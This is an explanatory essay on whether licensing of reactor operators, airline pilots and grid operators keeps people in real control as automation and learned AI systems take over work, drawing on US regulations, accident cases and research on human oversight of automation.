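# Licensing of human operators in nuclear power, aviation and grid control as a check on automation

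## What operator licensing is and why automation puts it in question

Operator licensing allows a person to run a dangerous machine or system only after they have passed an examination and received personal permission. In the United States, it covers nuclear reactor operators, airline pilots and the staff who direct the high-voltage electricity grid, among others. Reactor operators hold a "license", while pilots and grid operators hold a "certificate", but the arrangement is much the same, so all of these can be called operator licenses.

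Licensing in all three fields developed when people did most of the work by hand. Automation now does much of that work, and AI tools have begun to take on more. This raises the question of whether licensed operators still control the machines or only provide a legally required signature.

### Three jobs

A reactor operator works in the control room of a nuclear plant, typically on rotating shifts of 8 or 12 hours. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Power Plant Operators, Distributors, and Dispatchers*, the operator adjusts or holds the reactor's power, watches the turbines, generators and cooling systems, starts and stops equipment, and records readings. When something is abnormal, the operator has to find the cause and correct it. A senior reactor operator supervises and holds a separate licence to do so. Roughly 3,600 people hold active licences for power reactors, according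 to *Operator Licensing* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator.

Getting that licence takes years. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Reactor Operator Licensing* describes a written test on reactor theory, plant systems and procedures, followed by an operating test in which the candidate walks through the plant and then handles events on a simulator of it. Plant owners draft about nine in ten exams. The NRC reviews and approves the drafts, and its examiners run every operating test. The licence lasts six years and is valid only at the plant where the operator trained.

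Before a flight, an airline pilot checks the aircraft, its load, the fuel and the weather. Takeoff and landing require close coordination between the two pilots and air traffic control. In between, the pilots mostly monitor the engines, fuel, other systems and weather. The captain, legally the "pilot in command", may let the first officer fly, but "the captain remains responsible for the aircraft," according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Airline and Commercial Pilots*. Airline pilots need an airline transport pilot certificate, which normally requires at least 1,500 hours of flight time and passing a written and a practical exam.

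A grid system operator directs the flow of electricity from generators to substations and users, working in a control centre that is often far from any power station. Operators open and close circuit breakers and issue switching orders that route current around lines in need of repair. When a line or transformer fails, they must respond quickly, because one failure can overload neighbouring equipment and spread into a blackout across the network. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's reliability standards, certifies operators. Its exam covers job skills and the standards, and operators keep the credential by completing NERC-approved courses.

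### Licensing a person, a machine and a company

Regulators grant two other kinds of permission that are easy to confuse with an operator licence. They certify machines, which means they find that a design meets safety requirements, and they license companies or facilities, which allows an organisation to run a plant or an airline. Nuclear terminology adds to the confusion because the NRC's word "licensee", used alone, usually means the company that owns the reactor, not the person at its controls.

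Aviation regulators have certified aircraft and licensed pilots separately from the start. The FAA's *Photo Album* records that the Aeronautics Branch of the Department of Commerce issued its first type certificate on 29 March 1927, to the Buhl Airster biplane. Eight days later, the branch issued the first federal pilot licence. Airlines today also need their own certificate. The Atomic Energy Act (U.S. Congress, 1954) similarly separates commercial facility licences, in section 103, from operators' licences, in section 107. On the grid, NERC certifies individual operators, and companies must staff their control desks with certified operators.

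The distinction matters for automation because a regulator worried about a new control system can test the software, hold the company to account, or require that a qualified human stay in charge. Operator licensing is the third approach, and it will not necessarily remain effective when the machine changes.

The licensing regimes have different origins. Federal pilot licensing began with the Air Commerce Act of 1926. According to the FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, the aviation business itself pushed for regulation because it feared that unregulated aircraft and uncertified pilots would harm public confidence and safety. MacCracken, the lawyer and pilot who ran the new federal aviation branch, took licence number one after Orville Wright declined it, according to the FAA's *The First U.S. Federal Pilot License*. Wright no longer flew and saw no need for a licence to show that he had been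 first.

For reactors, section 107 requires the regulator to set uniform conditions for licensing individuals, determine their qualifications, issue licences, and suspend them for violations. The text is still in the U.S. Code, under *The Public Health and Welfare*. In 1980, the year after the accident at Three Mile Island, Congress ordered a plan for more intensive training and retraining so that operators would spot accidents early and respond effectively.

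Grid control was the last of the three fields to get binding rules. NERC's rules were voluntary guidelines for decades, and FERC, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, has noted that they carried no enforcement penalties. Congress passed the Energy Policy Act of 2005 in response to the blackout of August 2003, which *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (First and Faugust, 2025) calls the worst in US history. In March 2007 FERC approved 83 of the 107 standards NERC had filed, including the one on operator credentials. The approved standards became enforceable that June, with possible fines of up to $1 million a day, according to NERC's *Milestones*.

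### What automation can take over

"Automation" covers very different arrangements. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work of running a system into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A machine can take over any stage, wholly or partly, and leave the rest to a person. They also warned that automation changes human work as well as replacing it. For example, a pilot who no longer steers has to monitor the autopilot.

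One long-established device from each field shows how far apart the arrangements can be.

| Stage | State estimator (grid) | Collision avoidance system (airliner) | Protection system (reactor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | machine | machine | machine |
| Analysing it | machine | machine | machine |
| Deciding | person | machine | machine |
| Acting | person | usually the pilot | machine |

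A state estimator is a program that takes many meter readings, some of them wrong or missing, and calculates the most likely voltages and flows across the whole grid. The system operator decides what to do about the result. An airliner's collision avoidance system tracks nearby aircraft and, if one is coming dangerously close, issues an instruction to climb or descend, which the pilot then flies. A reactor protection system compares measurements such as neutron level and coolant pressure with fixed limits. If enough of its channels show that a limit has been exceeded, it drives the control rods into the core and shuts down the chain reaction without waiting for an operator.

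The collision avoidance system is advisory, meaning that it recommends an action that a person must take or approve. The reactor protection system is closed-loop, meaning that it senses, decides and acts by itself. On some Airbus models the autopilot can fly the avoidance manoeuvre, which makes collision avoidance closed-loop too and leaves the pilot to monitor the autopilot and disconnect it if necessary. The state estimator has less control than either system because it recommends nothing, but it still influences what the operator does, since a wrong picture of the grid can lead to a wrong decision just as bad advice can.

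All of these devices follow rules or equations that engineers wrote down. Operators can learn in training where the devices fail, and regulators can test them against their specifications. A learned AI system gets its behaviour from training on data, and no document sets out what it will do in every case, so its weaknesses may be unknown to everyone, including the operator, until it fails. Whether a system is learned is separate from whether it is advisory or closed-loop. A learned model may only make suggestions, while the reactor protection system acts entirely alone but follows written rules.

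The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects modernised power plant control rooms to automate some tasks, and it gives rerouting power during an outage as an example of dispatchers' work that is suited to automation. It still expects most of these jobs to remain, projecting that by 2035 reactor operator jobs will fall by 6 per cent and dispatcher jobs will rise by 1 per cent. However, the number of jobs is weak evidence of whether people or automated systems are in control.

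### Formal authority and effective control

Formal authority is the legal right to decide, refuse or override. Effective control is the practical power to change what the system does. A person can have formal authority without effective control, and *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains why this happens in firms.

In their model a superior has the right to choose a project, and a subordinate proposes one. With probability *E* the superior learns enough to judge the options herself, and raising *E* costs her effort. With probability *e* the subordinate learns enough to make a proposal. If she is informed, she picks her own best option, worth *B* to her. If she is uninformed and he is informed, her best move is to accept his proposal, which is worth *αB* to her on average, where *α* runs up to 1 and measures how well his preferences match hers. Her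 expected payoff is therefore

*E·B* + (1 − *E*)·*e·α·B* − *g*(*E*),

where *g*(*E*) is the cost of her effort. The middle term is the rubber stamp. Take some invented numbers, *E* = 0.1 and *e* = 0.95. The superior then makes a choice of her own one time in ten, approves the subordinate's choice in 85.5 per cent of cases, and in the remaining 4.5 per cent neither of them knows enough to act. She could overrule him every single time. She doesn't, because an uninformed veto would probably make things worse.

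In this setting, the operator is the superior and the automation is the subordinate. The model fits imperfectly because Aghion and Tirole had people with careers and private interests in mind, so for a machine *α* has to mean something like how good its choices are by the standards of a well-informed operator. The superior's best level of effort is the one at which (1 − *eα*)·*B* equals the marginal cost of further effort. As the automation improves, *e* and *α* approach 1 and the left side shrinks towards zero, so it becomes reasonable for the operator to put less effort into forming an independent view. Very high stakes counteract this by making *B* large. Training also counteracts it by making it easier for the operator to stay informed, and licensing rules work mainly through training.

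To control a machine effectively, an operator needs accurate information, time, skill and authority. None of these can make up for the lack of another, so a brilliant operator with only two seconds to act is no better placed than a mediocre one.

Information comes first because a reactor operator knows the state of the core only through instruments, and a grid operator knows the state of the grid only through a screen. If the display is wrong, even the best-trained operator will act on false information. The problem is worse when the same automation both recommends an action and supplies the data for judging it.

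Aghion and Tirole treat the condition of time as urgency, one of the things that shift real power to the subordinate. They give the example of outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they get involved only when they receive it. An operator who turns back to the process only when an alarm sounds is in much the same position, while one who has been following it all along has a head start.

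Operators find it hard to keep up their skills when a machine does the work. In remarks published by the Volpe Center, the aerospace engineer Amy Pritchett said that more powerful systems push pilots further from the core of the job than supervising an autopilot does for somebody used to flying by hand. "But you still have to recognize when to step in," she added. To have authority over the machine, an operator needs both the legal right to override it and a working switch to do so.

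A licence covers some of these conditions better than others. It helps give the operator authority, and it tests skill on the day of the exam and at intervals afterwards. The operator's information and time depend mostly on the equipment's designers and on how many staff the employer puts on a shift.

### What a licence is for

A licence could serve as a test of competence, a legal veto over the machine, or a way to assign blame when something goes wrong, and it can serve one of these functions without the others. For example, NERC's grid standard *Operating Personnel Credentials* allows uncertified staff to perform reliability tasks as long as a certified operator stationed at the same position supervises them directly, and that operator keeps "ultimate responsibility". To prove compliance, a company shows auditors a list of positions, the operators' certificates, and work schedules or logs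 of who was on duty.

Those records show that a qualified person was at the desk, but not whether that person could have changed what the system did. The standard also sets no limit on how much of the work software may do at a properly staffed position. A company could comply fully even if its operator approved every recommendation on the screen.

People hold three competing views of what licensing is worth under these conditions. The first is that the licence is a real check, because a trained person with the legal power to refuse stands between the machine and the public. The second is that the licensed person becomes a formality, approving what the automation proposes and taking the blame when it fails. The third is that safety should rest on design, so that no operator's mistake or absence can cause a disaster. The NRC's Part 53 rules allow for this approach at some reactors.

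## The view that licensing keeps people in command

The argument that licensing is a real check on automation is mostly legal. In all three fields, the rules reserve certain acts for licensed people, require them to stay at their posts while the machine runs, and give them wide powers in an emergency. In nuclear power and aviation, the regulator can punish the licensed person as well as the employer. Someone who takes this view can accept that automation does most of the work, but claims that it works under a person who can stop it and has good reason to do so when something looks wrong.

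### Who may touch a reactor's controls

Section 107 of the Atomic Energy Act, as it stands in the U.S. Code, instructs the NRC to license operators but does not mention control rooms, crew sizes or who must be present. The NRC added requirements on these matters by regulation and made them conditions of every power reactor's operating licence. The current text is in eCFR's *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities* (2026).

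Section 50.54(i) forbids a plant owner to let anyone without an operator's or senior operator's licence manipulate the controls. "Controls" here means only equipment whose manipulation "directly affects the reactivity or power level of the reactor", such as the mechanism that moves the control rods. Reactivity is a measure of whether the chain reaction is growing or dying away. Trainees and people loading or unloading fuel are exempt, but they must work under a licensed person who is present.

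Plenty of equipment besides the control rods can change a reactor's power indirectly. For example, sending colder water to the reactor can raise its power. Under 50.54(j), anyone operating such equipment needs the "knowledge and consent" of a licensed operator at the controls. This requirement is the closest the nuclear rules come to an explicit veto.

Section 50.54(k) requires a licensed operator to be at the controls whenever the reactor is operating. The NRC's *Guidance on Being Operator at the Controls of a Nuclear Power Plant* (1976) links this duty to the design requirement that every plant have a control room from which people can run it safely. In practice, the operator has to stay where they can see the instruments and alarms and reach the controls.

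The minimum crew depends on how many reactors are running and how many control rooms they share. A plant with one running reactor needs at least two senior operators and two operators on each shift. A plant with two running reactors needs two senior operators and three operators if the reactors share a control room, or three senior operators and four operators if they have separate ones. Whenever a reactor is running, a senior operator must be in the control room in addition to the person at the controls. These numbers date from the early 1980s, and the NRC has since accepted smaller crews for some newer designs.

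The operator's authority is clearest in an emergency. A plant's licence includes technical specifications, which are binding limits on how it may run. The NRC (1982) proposed letting plants depart from these limits in an emergency. The provision, now 50.54(x), applies when someone must act immediately to protect the public and no adequate action within the licence is immediately apparent. Under 50.54(y), a licensed senior operator must approve the departure beforehand. According to NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification*, no one of lower rank may approve it. So on a night shift with no manager on site, a senior operator can approve such a departure on their own judgement.

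Section 50.54(y) requires a senior operator's approval, which software cannot give because the regulations define a senior operator as a licensed individual. This is probably the strongest support in the nuclear rules for the view that licensing is a check on automation, because it requires a person to make a decision, while most of the other provisions require only that a person be present.

### What reactor operators have to prove

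An operator's right to refuse is of little use if they cannot tell when to use it. The examination rules in eCFR's *Operators' Licenses* (2026) address this directly. The written exam draws on 14 subjects, with seven more for senior operators. One of the 14 is the plant's control and safety systems, including how they fail and what they do automatically and manually. The operating test samples from 13 tasks, including recognising alarms and taking the right corrective action. In the standard retraining programme, operators deal with a failed nuclear instrument, the loss of a channel in the protection system, and a malfunction of an automatic control system that affects reactivity.

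Operators train for the possibility that the automation is wrong. But instructors can only rehearse failures they know about, so this training would help less with a learned AI system.

Applicants also need a medical examination, which licensed operators repeat every two years. The NRC must find that the applicant's health will not cause errors that endanger the public, though it bases this finding on the plant owner's certification.

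The quality of the exam depends on who writes it, and plant owners now usually do. *Proposed Rule* (Callan, 1997), by the NRC's senior staff official at the time, describes the trial that led to this arrangement. By the end of 1996, the NRC had given 34 exams drafted by plant owners to 84 operator candidates and 144 senior operator candidates. Of these, 88 per cent of the operator candidates and 91 per cent of the senior operator candidates passed. In fiscal year 1995, when the NRC and its contractors wrote the exams, 92 per cent of each group passed.

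Those numbers suggest that the change did not make the exam easier to pass. But NRC examiners told Callan's staff that the drafts often failed to test at the right level, and plant owners tended to resist making them harder. One of a later group of 12 exams passed review with questions too simple for a licensing exam. NRC staff blamed one of the agency's regional offices for the weak review, and pointed out that exams written by the NRC had sometimes had similar faults.

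Callan wanted to require plant owners to draft the exams. The current rule leaves this optional, and the NRC can take over an exam at any plant. Owners put forward only candidates who have finished a long training programme, so high pass rates do not by themselves show that the test is lax. They do mean that most of the selection happens inside the company, before the regulator sees the candidate.

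### The captain's final authority

Aviation has a simpler rule. Under 14 CFR 91.3, the pilot in command is directly responsible for the aircraft and is "the final authority" on its operation. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may break any of the general flight rules as far as the emergency demands. The pilot doesn't need anyone's approval to do this, whereas a reactor operator needs a senior operator's approval for a comparable step. The FAA can ask the pilot for a written report afterwards.

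Airlines must also follow 14 CFR Part 121, which requires at least two pilots on every flight, however capable the aircraft, and requires the airline to designate one of them as pilot in command. Pilots on duty must stay in their seats with their belts fastened from takeoff to landing, except when they leave for their duties, for physical needs or for a rest period with a replacement. This last rule is aviation's equivalent of the reactor operator's duty to stay at the controls.

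The captain shares some decisions with a dispatcher, a separately certificated employee who monitors the flight from the ground. Both are responsible for planning the flight and deciding to release it. Once it is under way, the captain commands the aircraft and crew. If either believes the flight cannot safely continue to its destination, the captain may not let it continue there unless no safer course exists.

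Both pilots need an airline transport pilot certificate and a type rating, which qualifies them for a particular model of aircraft and requires its own practical test. Captains also need a first-class medical certificate, which lasts a year for pilots under 40 and six months for older ones. Unlike a reactor operator's licence, the pilot certificate does not expire, but a pilot who falls behind on medicals or checks cannot use it.

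The 1,500-hour requirement resulted from the crash of Colgan Air flight 3407 on 12 February 2009. The turboprop stalled while approaching Buffalo, New York, and hit a house, killing all 49 people on board and one person on the ground. As the aircraft slowed, the stick shaker vibrated the control column to warn of an approaching stall. The captain should have lowered the nose, but he pulled back. When the stall protection system automatically pushed the column forward, he pulled against it.

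Congress responded in 2010 with a law requiring all airline pilots, including first officers, to hold the airline transport pilot certificate. First officers had previously needed only a commercial certificate, which a pilot could earn with about 250 hours of flight time. The FAA put the requirement into effect in 2013, with lower flight-hour minimums for military pilots and graduates of some aviation degree programmes.

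The Colgan 3407 accident is weak support for the view that licensing keeps people in command. Both pilots already had well over 1,500 hours, so the new 1,500-hour minimum would not have kept either of them out of the cockpit. The accompanying changes to training, which gave pilots practice in recovering from stalls, addressed the cause more directly. The captain also had complete authority over the aircraft and used it to override automation that was responding correctly. The power to override protects passengers only when pilots are examined and trained well enough to use it.

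### Grid operators and the power to cut off customers

The grid's rules give operators large powers indirectly. NERC uses "Transmission Operator" to mean a company and "System Operator" to mean the person at the desk, and most of its standards bind the company.

PER-003, the standard on operator credentials, requires different certificates for different jobs. For example, reliability coordinators, who oversee whole regions, need a different certificate from people who only balance supply and demand. PER-005, the training standard, requires each company to list the tasks that affect reliability, train its operators on them, and verify that each operator can perform their assigned tasks. Companies responsible for the most critical limits on the network must also use simulation for emergency training.

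To keep a NERC credential valid, grid operators have long needed 140 to 200 hours of approved training every three years, depending on the credential. Those who complete the training do not have to retake the exam, but reactor operators must pass an operating test every year and a new written exam in each retraining cycle of up to two years.

The operator's power to act comes from other standards. TOP-001 requires a transmission company to keep its part of the grid reliable, either by acting directly or by instructing others. Power plants and local distributors must follow these instructions unless they physically cannot or doing so would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements. IRO-001 gives reliability coordinators similar powers over their regions. EOP-011 requires emergency plans that include manual load shedding, in which an operator cuts off some customers to prevent a wider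 collapse.

A system operator can order a power station to change its output and can cut off power to part of a city. Few people in private employment have comparable authority, and it supports the view that licensed people are really in command.

However, the authority belongs to the company, which delegates it to whoever is on shift. An earlier standard, PER-001, expressly required companies to give operating staff the responsibility and authority to take real-time action. NERC retired it when it reorganised its operating standards, reasoning that the newer ones already covered this requirement. No current provision gives a grid operator the personal legal standing that 91.3 gives a captain.

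One surviving provision, in TOP-001, gives system operators some power over their automation. It requires companies to let them approve or refuse planned outages and maintenance of the monitoring and analysis tools they depend on. An operator can therefore stop the IT department from taking the alarm system down during a storm. The provision does not cover unplanned failures or the choice of tools.

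### Who is punished

A licence works as a check only if its holder has a reason to use it, such as the threat of losing it. The NRC can suspend or revoke an operator's licence for breaking its conditions, or for any conduct it considers a hazard to safe operation. It can also seek civil penalties, and a wilful violation can be a crime. The FAA can suspend or revoke a pilot's certificate, and can do so immediately if it declares an emergency. The pilot can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

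In grid control, fines fall on the company, not the operator. NERC can withdraw an operator's credential for gross or repeated negligence, but the personal consequences an operator faces come mostly from their employer.

Regulators have used their powers against individual operators. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the shutdown of Peach Bottom, a two-reactor plant in Pennsylvania, after learning that operators had been sleeping on shift, although there had been no accident. Others had played video games or thrown paper balls and rubber bands at each other. The NRC concluded that shift supervisors knew or should have known about the behaviour. In 1988 it proposed a $1.25 million fine for the owner, Philadelphia Electric, and fines of up to $1,000 each for more than 30 operators. The plant stayed shut for about two years.

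The NRC treated the operators' inattention at Peach Bottom as dangerous enough to close the plant, even though its equipment was working. But the inattention had gone on for months with licensed people in all the required positions, so shift records would have shown a full crew. The rule requiring a senior operator in the control room is supposed to provide supervision, and the supervisors at Peach Bottom failed too.

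Northwest Airlines flight 188 is the closest aviation parallel. On 21 October 2009 the Airbus A320 was flying 144 passengers from San Diego to Minneapolis on autopilot. The pilots had their laptops out and were discussing a new crew scheduling system. They missed radio calls for more than an hour and flew more than 100 miles past Minneapolis. They noticed only when a flight attendant called to ask when they would land, and then turned back and landed safely.

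Within a week the FAA revoked both pilots' certificates, citing failure to follow air traffic control instructions and careless and reckless operation. The pilots later dropped their appeals in a settlement that let them apply for new certificates after about ten months instead of the usual year. Congress and the FAA later banned airline pilots from using laptops and similar devices for personal purposes on the flight deck.

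The sanction was again real, and much heavier for the individuals than at Peach Bottom. But two qualified pilots had sat in their assigned seats for the whole flight, with full legal power to intervene, and the threat of losing their careers had not kept them attentive. Personal punishment probably discourages deliberate misconduct, but neither case gives much reason to think it keeps people's minds from wandering when a machine is doing the work well.

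### Refusing a recommendation

Suppose a program recommends a step, and the licensed operator suspects that the program is relying on a bad sensor. At a reactor, the program recommends withdrawing control rods to raise power. On an airliner, it recommends a more direct route that the captain thinks will run into a storm. At a grid control desk, it recommends waiting, but the operator thinks a line is about to overload and wants to cut power to some customers now.

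| | Reactor | Airliner | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may refuse | The operator at the controls, under a senior operator's direction | The captain; the first officer can object but has no final say | The system operator, with authority delegated by the company |
| Who must be told | The senior operator; also the NRC, if refusing means departing from the technical specifications | The dispatcher, if the route changes; also air traffic control, if the flight departs from its clearance | The reliability coordinator and affected neighbours, if an emergency is possible |
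| What refusal costs | Lost output, and perhaps a dispute with management | Fuel and delay; also a written report, if the captain used emergency powers | Customers lose power, and the company has to explain why |

Advice from a program has no legal force, so everyone in the table may refuse it, ordinarily without telling the regulator. This changes if a person with authority adopts the advice. A senior operator can direct the reactor operator to carry it out, and a reliability coordinator can turn it into an instruction that the grid operator's company has to follow. The company could then refuse only on the limited grounds that the standards allow, which do not include a belief that the program is probably wrong, unless the error would endanger people or equipment or break the law.

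A refusal that departs from the reactor's technical specifications has to meet more requirements. The senior operator must approve it in advance under 50.54(y), and the plant must notify the NRC within an hour. These duties are light compared with the consequences of a reactor accident, and they probably don't deter justified refusals.

The employer may be a greater deterrent. Under the Part 55 rules in eCFR, a reactor operator's licence expires when the operator leaves the plant that employs them, or when the plant owner decides that the operator no longer needs it. A dismissed pilot keeps a certificate that other airlines recognise, and a grid operator's credential is similarly portable. Reactor operators have the strictest licensing rules of the three but also depend most on a single employer.

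Federal law reduces this risk but does not remove it. Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act forbids nuclear employers to retaliate against workers who raise safety concerns, or who refuse to do something unlawful after telling the employer why it is unlawful. An operator who refuses a step that would break the technical specifications therefore has good protection, but one who loses the plant a day's output by rejecting a lawful recommendation that looks wrong has less.

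Grid operators face an even more visible downside, since cutting off customers causes certain harm now to avoid possible harm later. The US and Canadian task force that investigated the 2003 blackout recommended protecting operators from liability and retaliation when they shed load under approved guidelines. The recommendation suggests that formal authority alone is not enough to make operators act.

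### Does the law require a person to do anything?

The main legal objection to this view is that the rules restrict which people may operate a machine without requiring that any person operate it. Section 107 requires the NRC to license "individuals as operators", and Section 50.54(i) prohibits "anyone" without a licence from manipulating the controls. If an automatic system moves the control rods without human action, no unlicensed person has manipulated the controls. On this reading, a plant could comply with both provisions even if its operators never moved a control.

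The objection is right about those two provisions. Automatic protection systems have always moved control rods without an operator's involvement, and the NRC's design criteria require them to. No regulator has ever treated an automatic shutdown as unlicensed operation.

A defender of licensing can reply that Congress clearly expected operators to do the work themselves. According to the U.S. Code, the training plan Congress ordered in 1980 had to make licence renewal depend, where practicable, on whether the operator had been "actively and extensively engaged" in the licensed duties. Congress also asked the NRC to consider testing operators every six months, with simulator exams. These instructions would make little sense if operators only had to be present, but they do not require a plant to leave any particular task to a person.

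The rest of section 50.54 goes further than section 107. Paragraph (k) prohibits running the plant with an empty control room, paragraph (m) sets the size of the crew, and paragraph (y) allows only a human to approve emergency departures. Together they rule out a fully unattended reactor under the traditional rules, however good its automation, but they do not set a minimum amount of work for the crew.

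Paragraph (j) is harder to interpret. It requires an operator's knowledge and consent before anyone manipulates equipment that could affect reactor power. If an operator switches a simple water-level controller to automatic, it seems reasonable to say that they have consented to everything it does afterwards, because they know what it will do. The same blanket consent means much less for a system whose next action they cannot predict. The rule does not say how specific the consent has to be, and the value of (j) as a check on AI would depend heavily on the answer.

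Aviation and grid rules have the same structure. Part 121 requires two pilots in their seats but does not require them to fly by hand, and the FAA requires aircraft at Northwest 188's cruising altitude to have equipment that holds altitude automatically. NERC requires certified operators at the desk, but also relays that automatically disconnect customers when the grid's frequency falls too far. In each field, the law guarantees that a licensed person is present and may intervene, but lets designers and employers decide how to divide ordinary work between people and machines.

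For nuclear power, most of that guarantee is also in regulations that the NRC can rewrite without Congress. The NRC has already worded the rule differently for advanced reactors that it licenses under Part 53. According to the eCFR, people at those reactors may operate equipment, other than the controls, that affects reactor power only while a qualified individual is monitoring plant conditions. The equivalent sentence in Part 50 requires that individual's consent.

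The older rules may change as well. An executive order of May 2025 directed the NRC to overhaul its regulations, and NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* lists a rulemaking that covers both Part 50 and Part 55. The NRC announced the proposal in September 2026. One of its aims, according to gHale's *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (2026), is to "add flexibility for licensing reactor control-room staff". Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), a timetable from May, listed the proposal for July and the final rule for 31 March 2027. The proposal was about two months late, so the final rule may be late too.

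## The view that the licensed person becomes a formality

People who hold this view accept that the law requires a licensed person at the controls and allows that person to intervene, but they deny that this amounts to control. In their account, automation takes over the routine work and leaves operators to watch for rare failures, which people do badly. It then becomes sensible for operators to defer to the machine. Until an accident happens, their presence reassures everyone that somebody is checking. Operators also remain legally responsible, so they take the blame for accidents they could hardly have prevented.

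The first steps of this argument come from work on control rooms and cockpits, but the later ones come mostly from law and AI research and are less certain to apply to licensed operators.

### The tasks automation leaves behind

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants and flight decks. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate as much as they can. Operators are left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection. Their main job is to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails.

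Taking over requires practice, which the automation has removed. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. Bainbridge argued that an expert who has only watched for a long time may become inexperienced again. That person then has to step in when the plant is behaving strangely, which takes more skill than usual. She also suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills.

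An operator taking over also needs to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually run plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to act within seconds of an alarm has no time to do this.

Bainbridge thought monitoring was in some ways the worse task, although it looks easier. Experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Plants therefore rely on alarms, but somebody still has to notice when the alarm system fails. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

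Companies install an automatic controller because it does the job better than a person, and then ask a person to check it. If the computer weighs more factors than the operator can, and does so faster, the operator cannot check its decisions one by one and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She concluded that if a person must check the details, the computer has to make decisions using methods and a speed that the person can follow, even if that is less efficient. Many learned AI systems would not meet this condition, because even their developers cannot trace most of their decisions step by step.

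Bainbridge reasoned from earlier studies of attention and skill and reported no experiment of her own. Her conclusions about operators in highly automated plants were partly predictions.

### When going along with the machine makes sense

Even an alert and skilled operator has reason to defer to a very reliable machine. Suppose an operator catches 80 per cent of the machine's errors and wrongly overrides 1 per cent of its correct actions. If the machine errs with probability *p*, the share of overrides that are right is

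0.8*p* / (0.8*p* + 0.01(1 − *p*)).

These rates are invented, but they show how much depends on the machine.

| Per million decisions | Machine errs once in 100 | Machine errs once in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine errors | 10,000 | 100 |
| Errors the operator catches | 8,000 | 80 |
| Correct actions the operator overrides | 9,900 | 9,999 |
| Share of overrides that are right | about 45% | about 0.8% |

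The operator is equally good in both columns, but more than 99 in 100 overrides of the better machine are mistakes. An operator who approves 50 actions a shift and works 200 shifts a year would override the better machine about 100 times a year and be right, on average, less than once. Most people would learn to stop overriding, and their employer would probably encourage them to stop.

That could be the wrong lesson. Compared with approving everything, the operator's overrides are still worthwhile if

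0.8*p* × (cost of a missed error) > 0.01(1 − *p*) × (cost of a needless override).

When the machine errs once in 10,000 decisions, this holds if a missed error costs more than about 125 times as much as a needless override. A melted reactor core costs far more than 125 days of lost output, but most errors would do much less damage. The comparison therefore depends on the average cost of a missed error, which even a small chance of catastrophe can make large.

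Operators have to explain a needless override to their managers every few days, while a disaster they prevented may go unnoticed. An operator who responds sensibly to this feedback may defer to the automation more than the public would want.

The calculation also favours the operator by assuming that they still catch 80 per cent of errors when errors are very rare. If Bainbridge is right about attention, that rate will fall. At 20 per cent, a missed error would have to do about 500 times as much harm as a needless override. A needless override can also do serious harm. At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators cut back emergency cooling that had started automatically, and part of the core melted.

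### Who takes the blame

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argued that the operator of an automated system can protect the technology by absorbing the blame for a failure over which they had limited control, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Two of her main cases involve licensed operators.

Two weeks after the Three Mile Island accident, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it mainly on human error in a front-page headline. The presidential commission that investigated found systemic problems, but also said that without human failures the accident would have been minor. Yet the operators had no instrument that showed how much water covered the core. Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot had disconnected, and the pilots had stalled the aircraft.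 American news reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them.

Elish traces part of the problem to certification. Regulators certify an autopilot as equipment, and it counts as working properly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. They don't certify how well the pilot and the autopilot work together, so if the handover goes badly, only the pilot can officially have failed.

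She also discusses 14 CFR 91.3, the rule on the captain's final authority. She argues that computers have taken over much of the control while the captain's responsibility has stayed the same. On this reading, the rule mainly determines in advance who will be at fault.

Her cases support a narrower claim. She studied press coverage and public perceptions, not court judgments, and the crews in both accidents did make serious mistakes. She also gives the counterexample of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. The facts had emerged slowly, and investigators had found fault with the manufacturer before the story broke.

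Blame can also shift from the operator to the manufacturer. Early accounts of the two Boeing 737 Max crashes, in 2018 and 2019, blamed the pilots. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes how investigators then found a flaw in the automated flight controls and learned that Boeing had misled the FAA about them. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge. The operator may therefore be only the first to take the blame, particularly where investigations are as thorough as in aviation.

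### What the person is there to do

Crootof and her co-authors, three American law professors, complain that lawmakers often require a "human in the loop" without deciding what the human is for. They list nine possible roles. Someone in a corrective role fixes the machine's mistakes, and someone in a resilience role takes over or stops the system when it breaks down. Both must be able to change what the system does. Another role, justifying the system's decisions, requires understanding them but not the power to change them.

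The other six roles are less demanding. A person may be there to be held accountable, to slow things down, to show respect for the people affected, to connect users with the system, or to preserve a job. The sixth is the "stand-in" role, in which the person's presence shows that somebody has done something about the risks of automation. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop fill this role.

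Licensing is clearly meant to ensure that operators can correct the automation's errors and take over when it fails, but the shift records that companies show auditors would look the same if the operator were there only so that the company could say a human was involved.

Human review can reduce an automated system's errors and still leave many. Michigan used an automated system to accuse people of unemployment benefit fraud. An audit found that 93 per cent of the accusations made without human review were wrong, as were 44 per cent of those a person had reviewed.

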